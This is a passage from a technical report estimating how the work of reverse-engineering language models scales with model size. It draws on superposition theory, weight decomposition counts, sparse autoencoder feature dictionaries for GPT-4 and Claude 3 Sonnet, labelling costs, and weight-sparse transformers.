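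Behaviours can share parts, which would save some of the work. Tigges and colleagues note that induction heads support both the name task and the greater-than task. But a researcher who had studied induction heads elsewhere would still have had to study them again in GPT-2 small's name circuit, where their output serves as a pointer to the first "John" rather than copying the word that came next, as it usually does. The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, which a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gave as a reason for having become less optimistic about robust explanations.

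The behaviours researchers have traced are probably easier to trace than most. Wang and colleagues chose the name task partly because a simple procedure can solve it, and Lieberum and colleagues left factual knowledge out of their study. The average behaviour could take much more work, and the average amount of work could change with model size.

Nobody appears to have counted the behaviours of any language model, and it isn't obvious how to. Choosing between two names might be one behaviour, or it might be two if the model does something different when both names appear twice. Answering with A to D and answering with random letters look like one skill from the outside, but Chinchilla's correct letter heads process them differently. A researcher can't tell which behaviours to count separately before explaining them.

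## A 67-million-parameter model split into weight components

Researchers can try to count the parts of a language model's weights that have separate functions, though nobody can yet count the model's behaviours. In 2026, Goodfire counted about 10,000 parts in use in the layers of a small model with 67 million parameters. A forecaster could apply this ratio of weights to parts to larger models if the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of weights. Theoretical work on superposition gives some reason to expect that it does.

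### How many features a network can compute

A layer can store a vast number of features if each has its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. But a model also has to combine stored features into new ones. For example, it might combine "this text is in French" and "this text is a recipe" into "this is a French recipe", which is present only when both of the others are.

The obvious method uses one neuron per combination. If each feature has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, a neuron that adds two of them and subtracts 1 outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so computing them all this way would take that many neurons.

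Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that a network can do this with far fewer neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the activations of the neurons that read both "French" and "recipe" shows whether the text is a French recipe. Other features will activate some of those neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are present at once. Even when the original features overlap, the number of neurons one layer needs grows only as the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

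Small errors build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that reduce them. A network of width d can then carry out a computation with about d^1.5 features at each step. Since each layer has about d² weights, the number of features grows as the number of weights to the power 0.75.

They also proved that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, a weighted sum of the neurons can recover the combination of any pair. A researcher could therefore find features in a network that the network never uses. They warn that this may apply to some of the features sparse autoencoders find.

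### Why the limit depends on weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction, a minimum number of weights. Suppose a network's design is fixed and only its weights can change, and it has to compute 1,000 combinations and output them in any requested order. There are 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits. That is about 8,530 bits, or 8.5 per combination. For a million combinations, the minimum is about 18.5 bits each, which is slightly more than one weight per combination at 16 bits per weight.

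So the number of weights has to grow at least slightly faster than the number of features, because of the logarithm. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so the number of neurons has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of features. The limit still holds if the network gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, provided it is less than half. It weakens slightly if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, but the number of weights still has to grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

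Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It gives each output its own random set of neurons and sends the two relevant inputs to that set. Later work by Adler and others found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Hänni and colleagues' networks compute fewer features for their width. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's higher capacity to thresholding after each stage, which turns slightly wrong values back into exact ones.

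Adler and Shavit conclude that parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. If so, the proportional rule would be roughly right when work is measured in features. However, their conclusion rests on assumptions that may not apply to language models.

Their construction needs very few features to be present at once, because its size includes a factor of v × 2^v, where v is the number of features present. That factor is about 10,000 for 10 features and 21 million for 20. The features are also yes-or-no, while a language model may represent quantities that vary continuously.

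The lower limit concerns everything that a network design could be trained to compute. A single trained model computes only one function, which may be regular enough to need a much shorter description. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the result to language models by imagining the same design trained on many randomly shuffled copies of a text corpus. The counting argument would apply if every copy led to a substantially different model, but they don't prove that the models would differ this much.

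### Packing many small circuits into one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended this theory from yes-or-no features to whole circuits. They imagine many small networks, each doing an unrelated task, and ask how many of them a single large network could imitate if it had to do only a few of the tasks on any input. If there are T small networks with n parameters each, and at most k are active at once, the large network needs about

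N = k × T × n

parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits therefore grows in proportion to the large network's parameters. Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any cleverer design could do much better, because a network can't specify more operations than its weights have bits to describe.

Some of their mathematics was wrong, because errors grew too quickly from one layer to the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a follow-up post, repaired the construction. For a large network with D neurons per layer and small circuits with d neurons per layer, the maximum number of circuits is now about

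T = D² / (z² × d²)

where z is the number of circuits active at once. This again ignores logarithmic factors. D² is the number of weights between two layers, so the number of circuits still grows in proportion to the weights.

The number of circuits the network can hold depends heavily on how many are active at once. Suppose each layer has 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 small's MLPs, and each circuit uses 8. Without superposition, the network could hold 384 circuits, each with its own neurons. The formula allows about 5,900 circuits with 5 active at once, but only about 370 with 20 active, slightly fewer than without superposition.

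The errors that set this limit come from circuits that should be idle. Active circuits leak a little signal into idle ones that share their neurons, and in the next layer the idle circuits' weights pass it back as noise. A network that computes in only one layer doesn't have this problem, so experiments on such networks can make packing look easier than it is.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the theory on a network with hand-written weights that rotates pairs of numbers. A comment under the post says that the updated theory works when T × (d/D)² is below 0.004, so the small circuits together would have less than 0.4% as many weights as the large network. A network must then be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before it can hold more circuits than it could without sharing neurons. The comment adds that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run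 on a laptop. Language models are much wider, but nobody knows how wide their circuits are.

### What larger models use their capacity for

These are limits on how much a network could hold, but what it learns also depends on its training data. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied how models of different sizes divide their capacity among tasks.

They first trained small networks on a mixture of 32 simple tasks, some much more common than others. Each task has many features, and a feature's utility is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature matters to the task. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. In one mixture, the kth task has a frequency proportional to 1/k, and its jth feature has an importance proportional to 1/j². The fourth feature of the most common task and the first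 feature of the sixteenth most common task then both have 1/16 of the highest utility. Nineteen features have a higher utility than that, so a network of width 19 would learn nothing about the sixteenth task.

Small networks also have trouble retaining rare tasks during training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then reintroduced it. The small networks learned a little of it each time, then lost it as updates from the common tasks overwrote it. The larger networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so the networks kept what they learned of the rare task and built on it.

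The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Their internal representations also contained more features of these tasks.

This suggests that extra parameters mostly add features, including rarer ones, and don't just improve what a smaller model already does. That makes an exponent far below 1 less likely, but it doesn't determine the exponent, because the simple networks keep at most one feature per unit of width and so don't use superposition. Rare features may also take more work to explain, since a researcher has to search more text to find examples of each.

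### Splitting the weights into components

To count the mechanisms in a trained model, researchers need a way to find them. Goodfire used parameter decomposition, which, unlike sparse autoencoders and transcoders, splits up the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) call their version adversarial parameter decomposition.

The researchers first write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called rank-one matrices. Each piece has an input pattern and an output pattern. It measures how much of the input pattern is in the incoming list of values and adds that much of the output pattern to the result. For example, a piece might detect the pattern for "the previous word was *an*" and add one that favours words starting with a vowel.

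The researchers provide more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, in case the model's mechanisms overlap. A remainder term covers any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix, and training keeps this term small.

A matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, and most of them don't help explain the model. The method therefore trains a second network to predict how necessary each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training penalises the total of these scores, which favours splits that need only a few pieces for any one token.

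The method also requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces is removed, wholly or in part. Removing them all together isn't a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece raises the score of a word and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output.

There are far too many combinations to try, so the researchers sample them in two ways. One removes random amounts of the unnecessary pieces. The other is an adversarial search that repeatedly adjusts the amounts to do as much damage as possible. Training then improves the pieces and the predictions until the search does less damage. Wang and colleagues used a similar search for the worst combinations of heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, but only to test a finished explanation.

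Training also penalizes pieces that are needed on many tokens. Without this penalty, nothing in training would separate two unrelated mechanisms that fit into one piece. The paper describes a toy network in which 64 separate circuits could collapse into eight pieces, so counting pieces would miss most of the circuits. Even with the penalty, the researchers saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the input matched the piece's pattern and the other when it matched the reverse.

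The paper calls these pieces subcomponents because several of them, in different matrices, can belong to one larger component. It presents a way to group them but rarely uses it, since most pieces were interpretable on their own. The counts below are of single pieces, which this report calls weight components.

### The count

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. It has four layers, a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per MLP, so each layer has as many weights as a layer of GPT-2 small. The layers hold about 28 million parameters. The other 39 million are in the token embedding, which the researchers did not decompose.

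The decomposition split the 24 matrices in the layers into 38,912 available components. After training, 9,972 were in use, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were needed for each token.

| Layer | Components in use | Needed per token | Weights per component in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 8,300 |
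| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2,000 |
| All four | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2,800 |

The four layers have equal numbers of weights, but layer 0 uses 4.4 times as many components as layer 1. At least in this model, parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms in a single layer, although the differences might average out over a deep model.

The model has fewer components than MLP neurons (12,288), even though the components also cover attention. Some attention components span several heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of what these components do.

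The researchers found the components about as interpretable as the parts that transcoders produce, and used them to trace how the model produces some of its outputs. In one case, they edited a few components by hand to change the emoticons that the model predicts, and the predictions changed as expected.

If interactions between components also need explaining, the number of cases is much larger. The 9,972 components form about 50 million pairs. Only 205 components are needed for a typical token, and they form about 21,000 pairs. The components in many of those pairs may not affect each other.

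### How much of the model the components capture

How well the components can replace the model depends on how many are kept. The original model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 2.71. With every component kept and only the remainder removed, the loss was 2.72.

A difference of 0.01 in loss can matter because a model needs a lot of computation to make small improvements late in training. The researchers therefore also report how much of its training compute the original model had used when it had the same loss as the split model. The figure was 82% with every component running, 27% with the supposedly unnecessary components removed by random amounts, and 8 to 12% with various stricter rules for removing them.

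In the harder, adversarial tests, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the altered model's predictions moved from the original's, using a score that is 0 when the predictions are identical and about 67 when every matrix in the layers is set to zero. The score was 0.8 when the search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So some supposedly unnecessary components must matter in combinations that a longer search can find.

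The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable. That may be right if the decomposition is meant only to describe how the model normally works. But a developer who wants to show that a model has no harmful mechanism needs to know that the components labelled unnecessary on an input do nothing there, and the longer tests show that this isn't yet true.

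Replacing all four MLPs with the decomposition increased the loss less than replacing them with transcoders, for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods for the same objectives, although the transcoders, unlike the weight components, overfitted to their objective.

### Applying the ratio to larger models

At 2,800 weights per component, GPT-2 small's layers would have about 30,000 components, and a model with a trillion weights in its layers would have about 360 million. *Beyond Top Activations* estimated a cost of $2.20 per human check for image neurons. At that price, having people check each component once would cost about $66,000 for GPT-2 small and $790 million for the larger model.

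The figure for GPT-2 small is the safer of the two because its layers are the same size as those Goodfire decomposed, and it has three times as many of them. The estimates still depend on which layer's ratio is used. At layer 0's ratio, the trillion-weight model would have about 520 million components, and at layer 1's, about 120 million.

A larger uncertainty is whether the ratio stays the same as models get wider. Describing a component takes two lists of numbers, one for the pattern it reads and one for the pattern it writes. At a width of 768, the two lists total 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. So 2,800 weights per component is roughly the number of values needed to describe a component, and the full description of all 9,972 components is not clearly shorter than the weights themselves. The benefit is that researchers can study the components separately.

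In a wider model, those lists are longer. If each component needs proportionally more weights, the number of components per matrix will grow in proportion to the width, not its square. The 67-million-parameter model averages 0.54 components per matrix for each unit of width. A model with a trillion layer weights and a width of 10,000 would have about 5,000 matrices, so at the same rate it would have 27 million components, a thirteenth of the first estimate. From GPT-2 small's layers to that model's, the number of components would grow as the number of weights to the power of 0.73 instead of 1.

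The theory of packed circuits points towards the higher figure, because it holds that wide networks can reuse the same patterns in many circuits, so a circuit doesn't need more weights just because the patterns are longer. We can't tell from Goodfire's count which figure is right, because it covers only one width. Decomposing a second model with the same depth and training data but twice the width would help. Its layers would have four times as many weights, so it would have about 40,000 components if their number grows in proportion to the weights, and about 20,000 if it grows in proportion to the width.

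The count also depends on the researchers' choices. Training balances five goals, including accuracy and the number of components, and a different balance could give a different count. Grouping components that work together would reduce the count, while separating those that do two jobs would increase it. When the other components are removed, the surviving ones perform only as well as a model trained with 8 to 27% of the compute. Capturing the remaining performance might take many more components, especially if it comes from rare skills like those that Huang and colleagues studied.

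The count leaves out the embedding, which holds 58% of this model's parameters, so the ratio applies only to the layers of a larger model. Dividing all 67 million parameters by the 9,972 components would give about 6,700 parameters per component and lower the estimate for a trillion-parameter model to about 150 million components.

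## Feature counts in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

The number of features in a model is the main alternative to parameter count as a measure of the work needed to reverse engineer it. If a complete explanation consists mostly of descriptions of features, the work depends on how many features there are, not on how many parameters store them. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, respectively, but neither company could tell how many remained.

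### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on another model's activations. Researchers run the model on billions of tokens of text and record its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. This gives a list of numbers for each token, whose length is the model's width. The autoencoder has a dictionary of entries, each with a direction in the activations. For each token, it computes how active each entry should be, multiplies each entry's direction by its activity and adds up the results. The sum should be close to the original list.

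If the autoencoder could use every entry on every token, it could rebuild the list without any single entry having a clear meaning. Training therefore also rewards it for using few entries at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe Anthropic's version, in which training minimises

loss = squared error + λ × total activity of the entries

A larger λ leads to fewer active entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their autoencoder, developed at OpenAI, keeps the k most active entries on each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose the number of active entries directly, and avoids the penalty's side effect of making all the activities too small.

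Researchers choose the number of dictionary entries before training, so a dictionary of a million entries doesn't show that the model has a million features. Some entries also stop responding to anything during training, so the number of live entries is a better count of what the autoencoder found. Both teams called an entry dead if it was inactive across 10 million tokens.

An autoencoder can have more parameters than the language model it is trained on. Gao and colleagues trained one with a dictionary of 131,072 entries on the activations of a single layer of GPT-2 small. Each entry has 768 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights, so the autoencoder has about 201 million parameters, while GPT-2 small has 124 million.

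### The dictionaries of 2024

Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time, and published the results in May 2024. OpenAI published a dictionary for a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 in June.

| Model | Dictionary entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
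| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary had more live entries than Anthropic's largest, though it was half the size. Gao and colleagues had changed how the dictionary was initialized and added a loss term that revived dead entries. In their tests, up to 90% of entries died without such measures.

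Many of the entries had recognisable meanings. One of Anthropic's entries was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although Anthropic had trained the dictionary only on text. When Templeton and colleagues raised that entry's activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another entry was active on many kinds of error in code. Raising its activity made the model report an error in a correct program, and lowering it made the model ignore a real one.

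The features also mostly didn't match individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. A count of neurons, which is easy to work out from a model's shape, therefore can't replace a count of features.

The dictionaries left out a lot. On a typical token, Anthropic's used fewer than 300 entries and accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrusted that measure because zeroing the activations does so much damage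 that even a poor dictionary scores well.

The 10% figure is for a single layer, with the rest of GPT-4 running normally. OpenAI also warned in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that many of the features had no clear pattern, and that researchers would still have to work out how the model computes and uses them.

### How the dictionary grows with the model

Gao and colleagues measured how the error falls as the dictionary grows. Their error score is 0 for perfect rebuilding and 1 for always guessing the average activations. For GPT-4 with 32 active entries per token, their published formula comes to

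error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^−0.163

where n is the number of entries. An error of 0.40 takes about 225,000 entries, 0.30 takes about 16 million, and 0.25 takes about a billion. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula mainly to dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries, so the largest of these numbers is a long extrapolation.

In this formula, the error never falls below 0.20, however large the dictionary is. Allowing more active entries lowers this limit slightly, to about 0.18 with 128 active entries. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. In the first case, even an infinitely long list of features would be incomplete.

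The researchers repeated the experiment on a series of models with the same design as GPT-4 to see how the dictionary has to grow with the model. The smallest used around a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With 32 active entries, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The error also fell more slowly in larger models as the dictionary grew.

Because error falls more slowly with dictionary size in the larger model, the ratio between the dictionary sizes that a large and a small model need depends on the target error. Suppose the part of the error above the limit falls as n^−0.25 in a small model and as n^−0.2 in a large one, where n is the number of dictionary entries. Halving it would take 16 times as many entries in the small model and 32 times as many in the large one. The difference between the two models grows as the target error gets lower. Estimating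 a scaling exponent for features would therefore require choosing a level of error first.

Gao and colleagues ordered their models by pretraining compute and didn't give parameter counts, so their results can't be converted into features per parameter. They did find that a larger model needs a larger dictionary, so by this measure the exponent relating features to parameters isn't zero.

The compute needed to train a dictionary grows faster than the dictionary. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary with n entries grew as n^0.65, and the compute per token grows in proportion to n. A dictionary ten times larger therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expected the token requirement to grow faster eventually, because each entry needs some training examples. If it grew in proportion to n, a dictionary ten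 times larger would need 100 times as much compute.

Returns on that compute fall steeply. Gao and colleagues fitted a second formula for the lowest error that a given amount of compute can reach:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

Here C is the compute used to train the autoencoder, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the formula held that far, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would have an error of about 0.15.

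### How the dictionary grows with the data

Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for each name. They gave the model a phrase containing the name, took the five most active features and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe each one. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the named thing.

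Names that were common in the training text usually had a feature, and rare names usually didn't. The threshold followed nearly the same rule for all three dictionaries. A concept had an even chance of its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below

1 / number of live entries

The smallest dictionary, with about a million live entries, had features for concepts that occur about once in a million tokens. The largest had features for concepts as rare as about once in 12 million tokens.

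A village mentioned 100 times in a text of 100 billion tokens comes up once in a billion tokens on average. By this rule, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live entries to be likely to have one for the village. If 65% of the entries died, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the researchers would have to start with nearly 3 billion. The village would need about 8,000 mentions in the same text to have an even chance of an entry in Anthropic's dictionary.

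The rule doesn't include the model's size, so it gives the same answer for two models trained on the same text, even if one has a hundred times as many parameters. But the smaller model may never have learned about the village, in which case no dictionary would find a feature for it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, only the larger language models learned the rare tasks, which suggests that this would happen often. The number of features a researcher could find would then depend on both what the text contains and how much of it the model can learn.

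Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the effects of model size and training data are hard to separate. The number of features could rise with parameter count across model generations even if the additional text caused most of the increase.

The text used to train the dictionary was much like the text used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two determines the threshold. Training a modest dictionary on specialised material, such as chemistry papers, could help researchers find rare features, but only if the threshold depends on the dictionary's text.

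A model's activations may represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A researcher who understood those two features wouldn't need a third. The billion entries in the village example may therefore overstate what a person has to describe, especially if models represent most rare things by combining common features.

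### Estimates of the total

Templeton and colleagues gave no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. They thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer than the full number, even in the one layer they studied. One reason was that the model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

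OpenAI wrote in an announcement that fully mapping the concepts in frontier models might take "billions or trillions" of features. These estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the announcement includes no calculation for either.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number at "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He stated this as a belief and didn't explain how he reached it. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure seems to be the size of the largest dictionary, in which about 12 million entries were live.

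The frequency rule gives some support for a figure in the billions. Suppose a model learns a concept after about 1,000 mentions and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The rarest concept it learns then occurs once in 10 billion tokens, and a dictionary would need about 10 billion live entries to include a feature for it. But the 1,000 is a guess. If a model needed 100,000 mentions, the dictionary would need only about 100 million live entries.

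A billion features would fit in a model that counts as small today, with a few parameters for each. Adler and Shavit's counting argument implies that a billion features need at least 28 bits of weights each. That takes 1.8 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight, or about 8 billion at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. This limit may not constrain a particular trained model.

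If a person took one minute to check each feature and worked 2,000 hours a year, checking the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary would take about 100 years. Checking a billion features would take about 8,300 years.

### One feature or eleven

These totals depend on the assumption that features are definite things that researchers can count. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet cast doubt on this. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for a narrower aspect of the city. Researchers call this feature splitting.

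Live entries also grew about elevenfold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, from 1.0 million to 12 million, so if San Francisco were typical, splitting could account for nearly all the growth. At least some of the new entries represent concepts that the smallest dictionary had missed, since Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries with no counterpart in the smallest. They didn't report what share of the new entries came from splitting, and that share can't be estimated from San Francisco alone, a single example they chose to illustrate splitting.

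Eleven features for San Francisco probably don't take eleven times as much work to describe as one. They lie close together in the activations and have related meanings, so a researcher could describe them as a family and list the differences. The work would then grow more slowly than the number of features in the dictionary.

Splitting doesn't stop at any natural dictionary size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild any activations perfectly with a single active entry, by having one entry for every possible list of activation values, but it would explain nothing. So researchers can't tell from the error score when they have found the right number of features, and the count always depends partly on the dictionary they chose.

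Some properties vary continuously. A model might represent the time of year as a position on a circle, so that late December is next to early January. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Autoencoders with more entries divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one entry for each arc. Each increase in entries lowered the loss slightly, and an autoencoder could use dozens of entries before the improvement stopped. A researcher who counted the entries would report dozens of features, although one description of the circle would be enough.

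Entries spent on the circle are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. In their model, the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so a larger α means that frequencies fall faster. The loss on each feature falls as m^−β when the autoencoder gives it m entries. If β is larger than α, the number of distinct features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

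N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger would find only 25 times as many features. In a simulation where one curved family was more common than anything else, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

Whether real dictionaries behave this way is unknown. Michaud and colleagues estimated α from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. When they sorted the entries by how often they were active, frequency fell with a slope of 0.57 to 0.74, which they took to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless case. They also gave a more speculative estimate of α, 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size.

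Michaud and colleagues estimated β at about 0.05 from hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which could absorb at least 10,000 entries. But when they let the points vary in distance from the centre, as a feature does when it can be present weakly or strongly, adding entries stopped improving the autoencoder after about two per dimension. They thought this version was more realistic, and called it probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

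They also looked for crowded entries in dictionaries trained on real models. If an autoencoder had divided a curved family finely, many entries would point in almost the same direction. In a dictionary of about 262,000 entries trained on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, only 10 to 100 entries had a near-identical neighbour, and the neighbours they checked were all dead. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a sizeable share of entries had near-identical neighbours, though some of those may have been duplicates.

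### The cost of labelling

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so a machine has to do it. The method that OpenAI used to label and score GPT-2 XL's neurons also works on features. When Templeton and colleagues applied it to 100 random features and 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4, the features scored significantly better.

Labelling a feature is cheap. If the labelling system reads 2,000 tokens of examples per feature at $1 per million tokens, a million labels would cost about $2,000 and a billion would cost $2 million. Checking the labels would cost much more, because their errors may show up only across many texts. To check four features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 examples for each. At 100 tokens per example and the same price, checking a million features this way would cost $100,000.

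| Job | Per million features | Per billion features |
|---|---|---|
| AI system writes a label (2,000 tokens) | $2,000 | $2 million |
| AI system grades 1,000 examples (100,000 tokens) | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Person checks one label ($2.20) | $2.2 million | $2.2 billion |

The two AI rows are calculated from the assumed price, and the last row uses the estimate for image neurons from *Beyond Top Activations*. If the AI system were ten times cheaper or more expensive, the AI rows would change by the same factor. The figures in all three rows grow in proportion to the number of features, so they don't increase the exponent unless features become harder to label.

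The scoring method can fail to detect that a label is too broad, as it did for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific. Catching these errors requires checking texts that match the label, which they called "extremely expensive" with GPT-4. They instead used a cheaper program that describes features as patterns of words, but it can capture only simple patterns.

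Rare features also need more text. To find 20 examples of a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, researchers have to run the model on about 20 billion tokens. A single run can collect examples for every feature, so the amount of text needed depends mainly on the rarest feature and hardly at all on the number of features. Most of the work is running the model, which takes more compute for larger models.

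### Features per parameter

If every model had the same number of features per parameter, feature count and parameter count would give the same forecast. The published dictionaries don't establish whether models share such a ratio. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-2 small had one entry for every 950 parameters in the model. Their GPT-4 dictionary had about one for every 110,000, using Erdil's estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters. The difference comes from the researchers' choice of dictionary size, and each dictionary covers only one layer.

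Anthropic hasn't published Claude 3 Sonnet's parameter count, so its ratio of features to parameters can't be calculated. Even with that count, the ratio would depend on how many live dictionary entries the training method kept and on how the features in different layers overlap. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models spread many features across several layers, and that a dictionary for one layer can't properly capture those that later layers help to represent. Multiplying one layer's feature count by the number of layers would count some features many times, because the residual stream carries them from one layer to the next.

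Gao and colleagues' experiment on a series of models with the same design comes closest to a test. It suggests that larger models have more features but doesn't show how many more. Researchers could find the exponent for a chosen level of error by repeating the experiment on open models whose parameter counts are public. They would have to use the same text for every model, because otherwise they would also be measuring the effect of the data.

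## Sparse weights and circuit size

Researchers can test whether parameter count determines how hard a model is to explain by keeping the number of parameters fixed and changing how the model uses them. If it did, two models of the same size would take the same work to explain, regardless of how they were trained. OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, and a later study trained two copies of GPT-2 small in different ways.

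### Training a model with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every value in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections.

The models are similar to GPT-2 in design and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with no limit on the number of nonzero weights and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

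Sparse weights were meant to reduce superposition. A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of values in the residual stream, and spreading a concept across extra neurons uses up connections that the model needs for other things.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model must close a string of text with either a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it.

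They divided the model into nodes, which are much smaller than the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small's name circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one of the values that the head computes for a token), or a point where a layer reads or writes one value in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

The search gives every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation on the training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The researchers kept just enough nodes to reach an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%, and counted the edges that remained.

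When a sparse and a dense model predicted Python code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The ratio was roughly the same whatever error the researchers allowed. This comparison matches the models on ability, not on parameter count, so it doesn't show what sparsity does at a fixed parameter count. The researchers also switched off only the nodes in the circuit and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged its performance on the task.

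### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In code such as print("hello"), the model reads the opening bracket and quotation mark as one token. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the model records a single quotation mark in one value of the residual stream and a double quotation mark in another.

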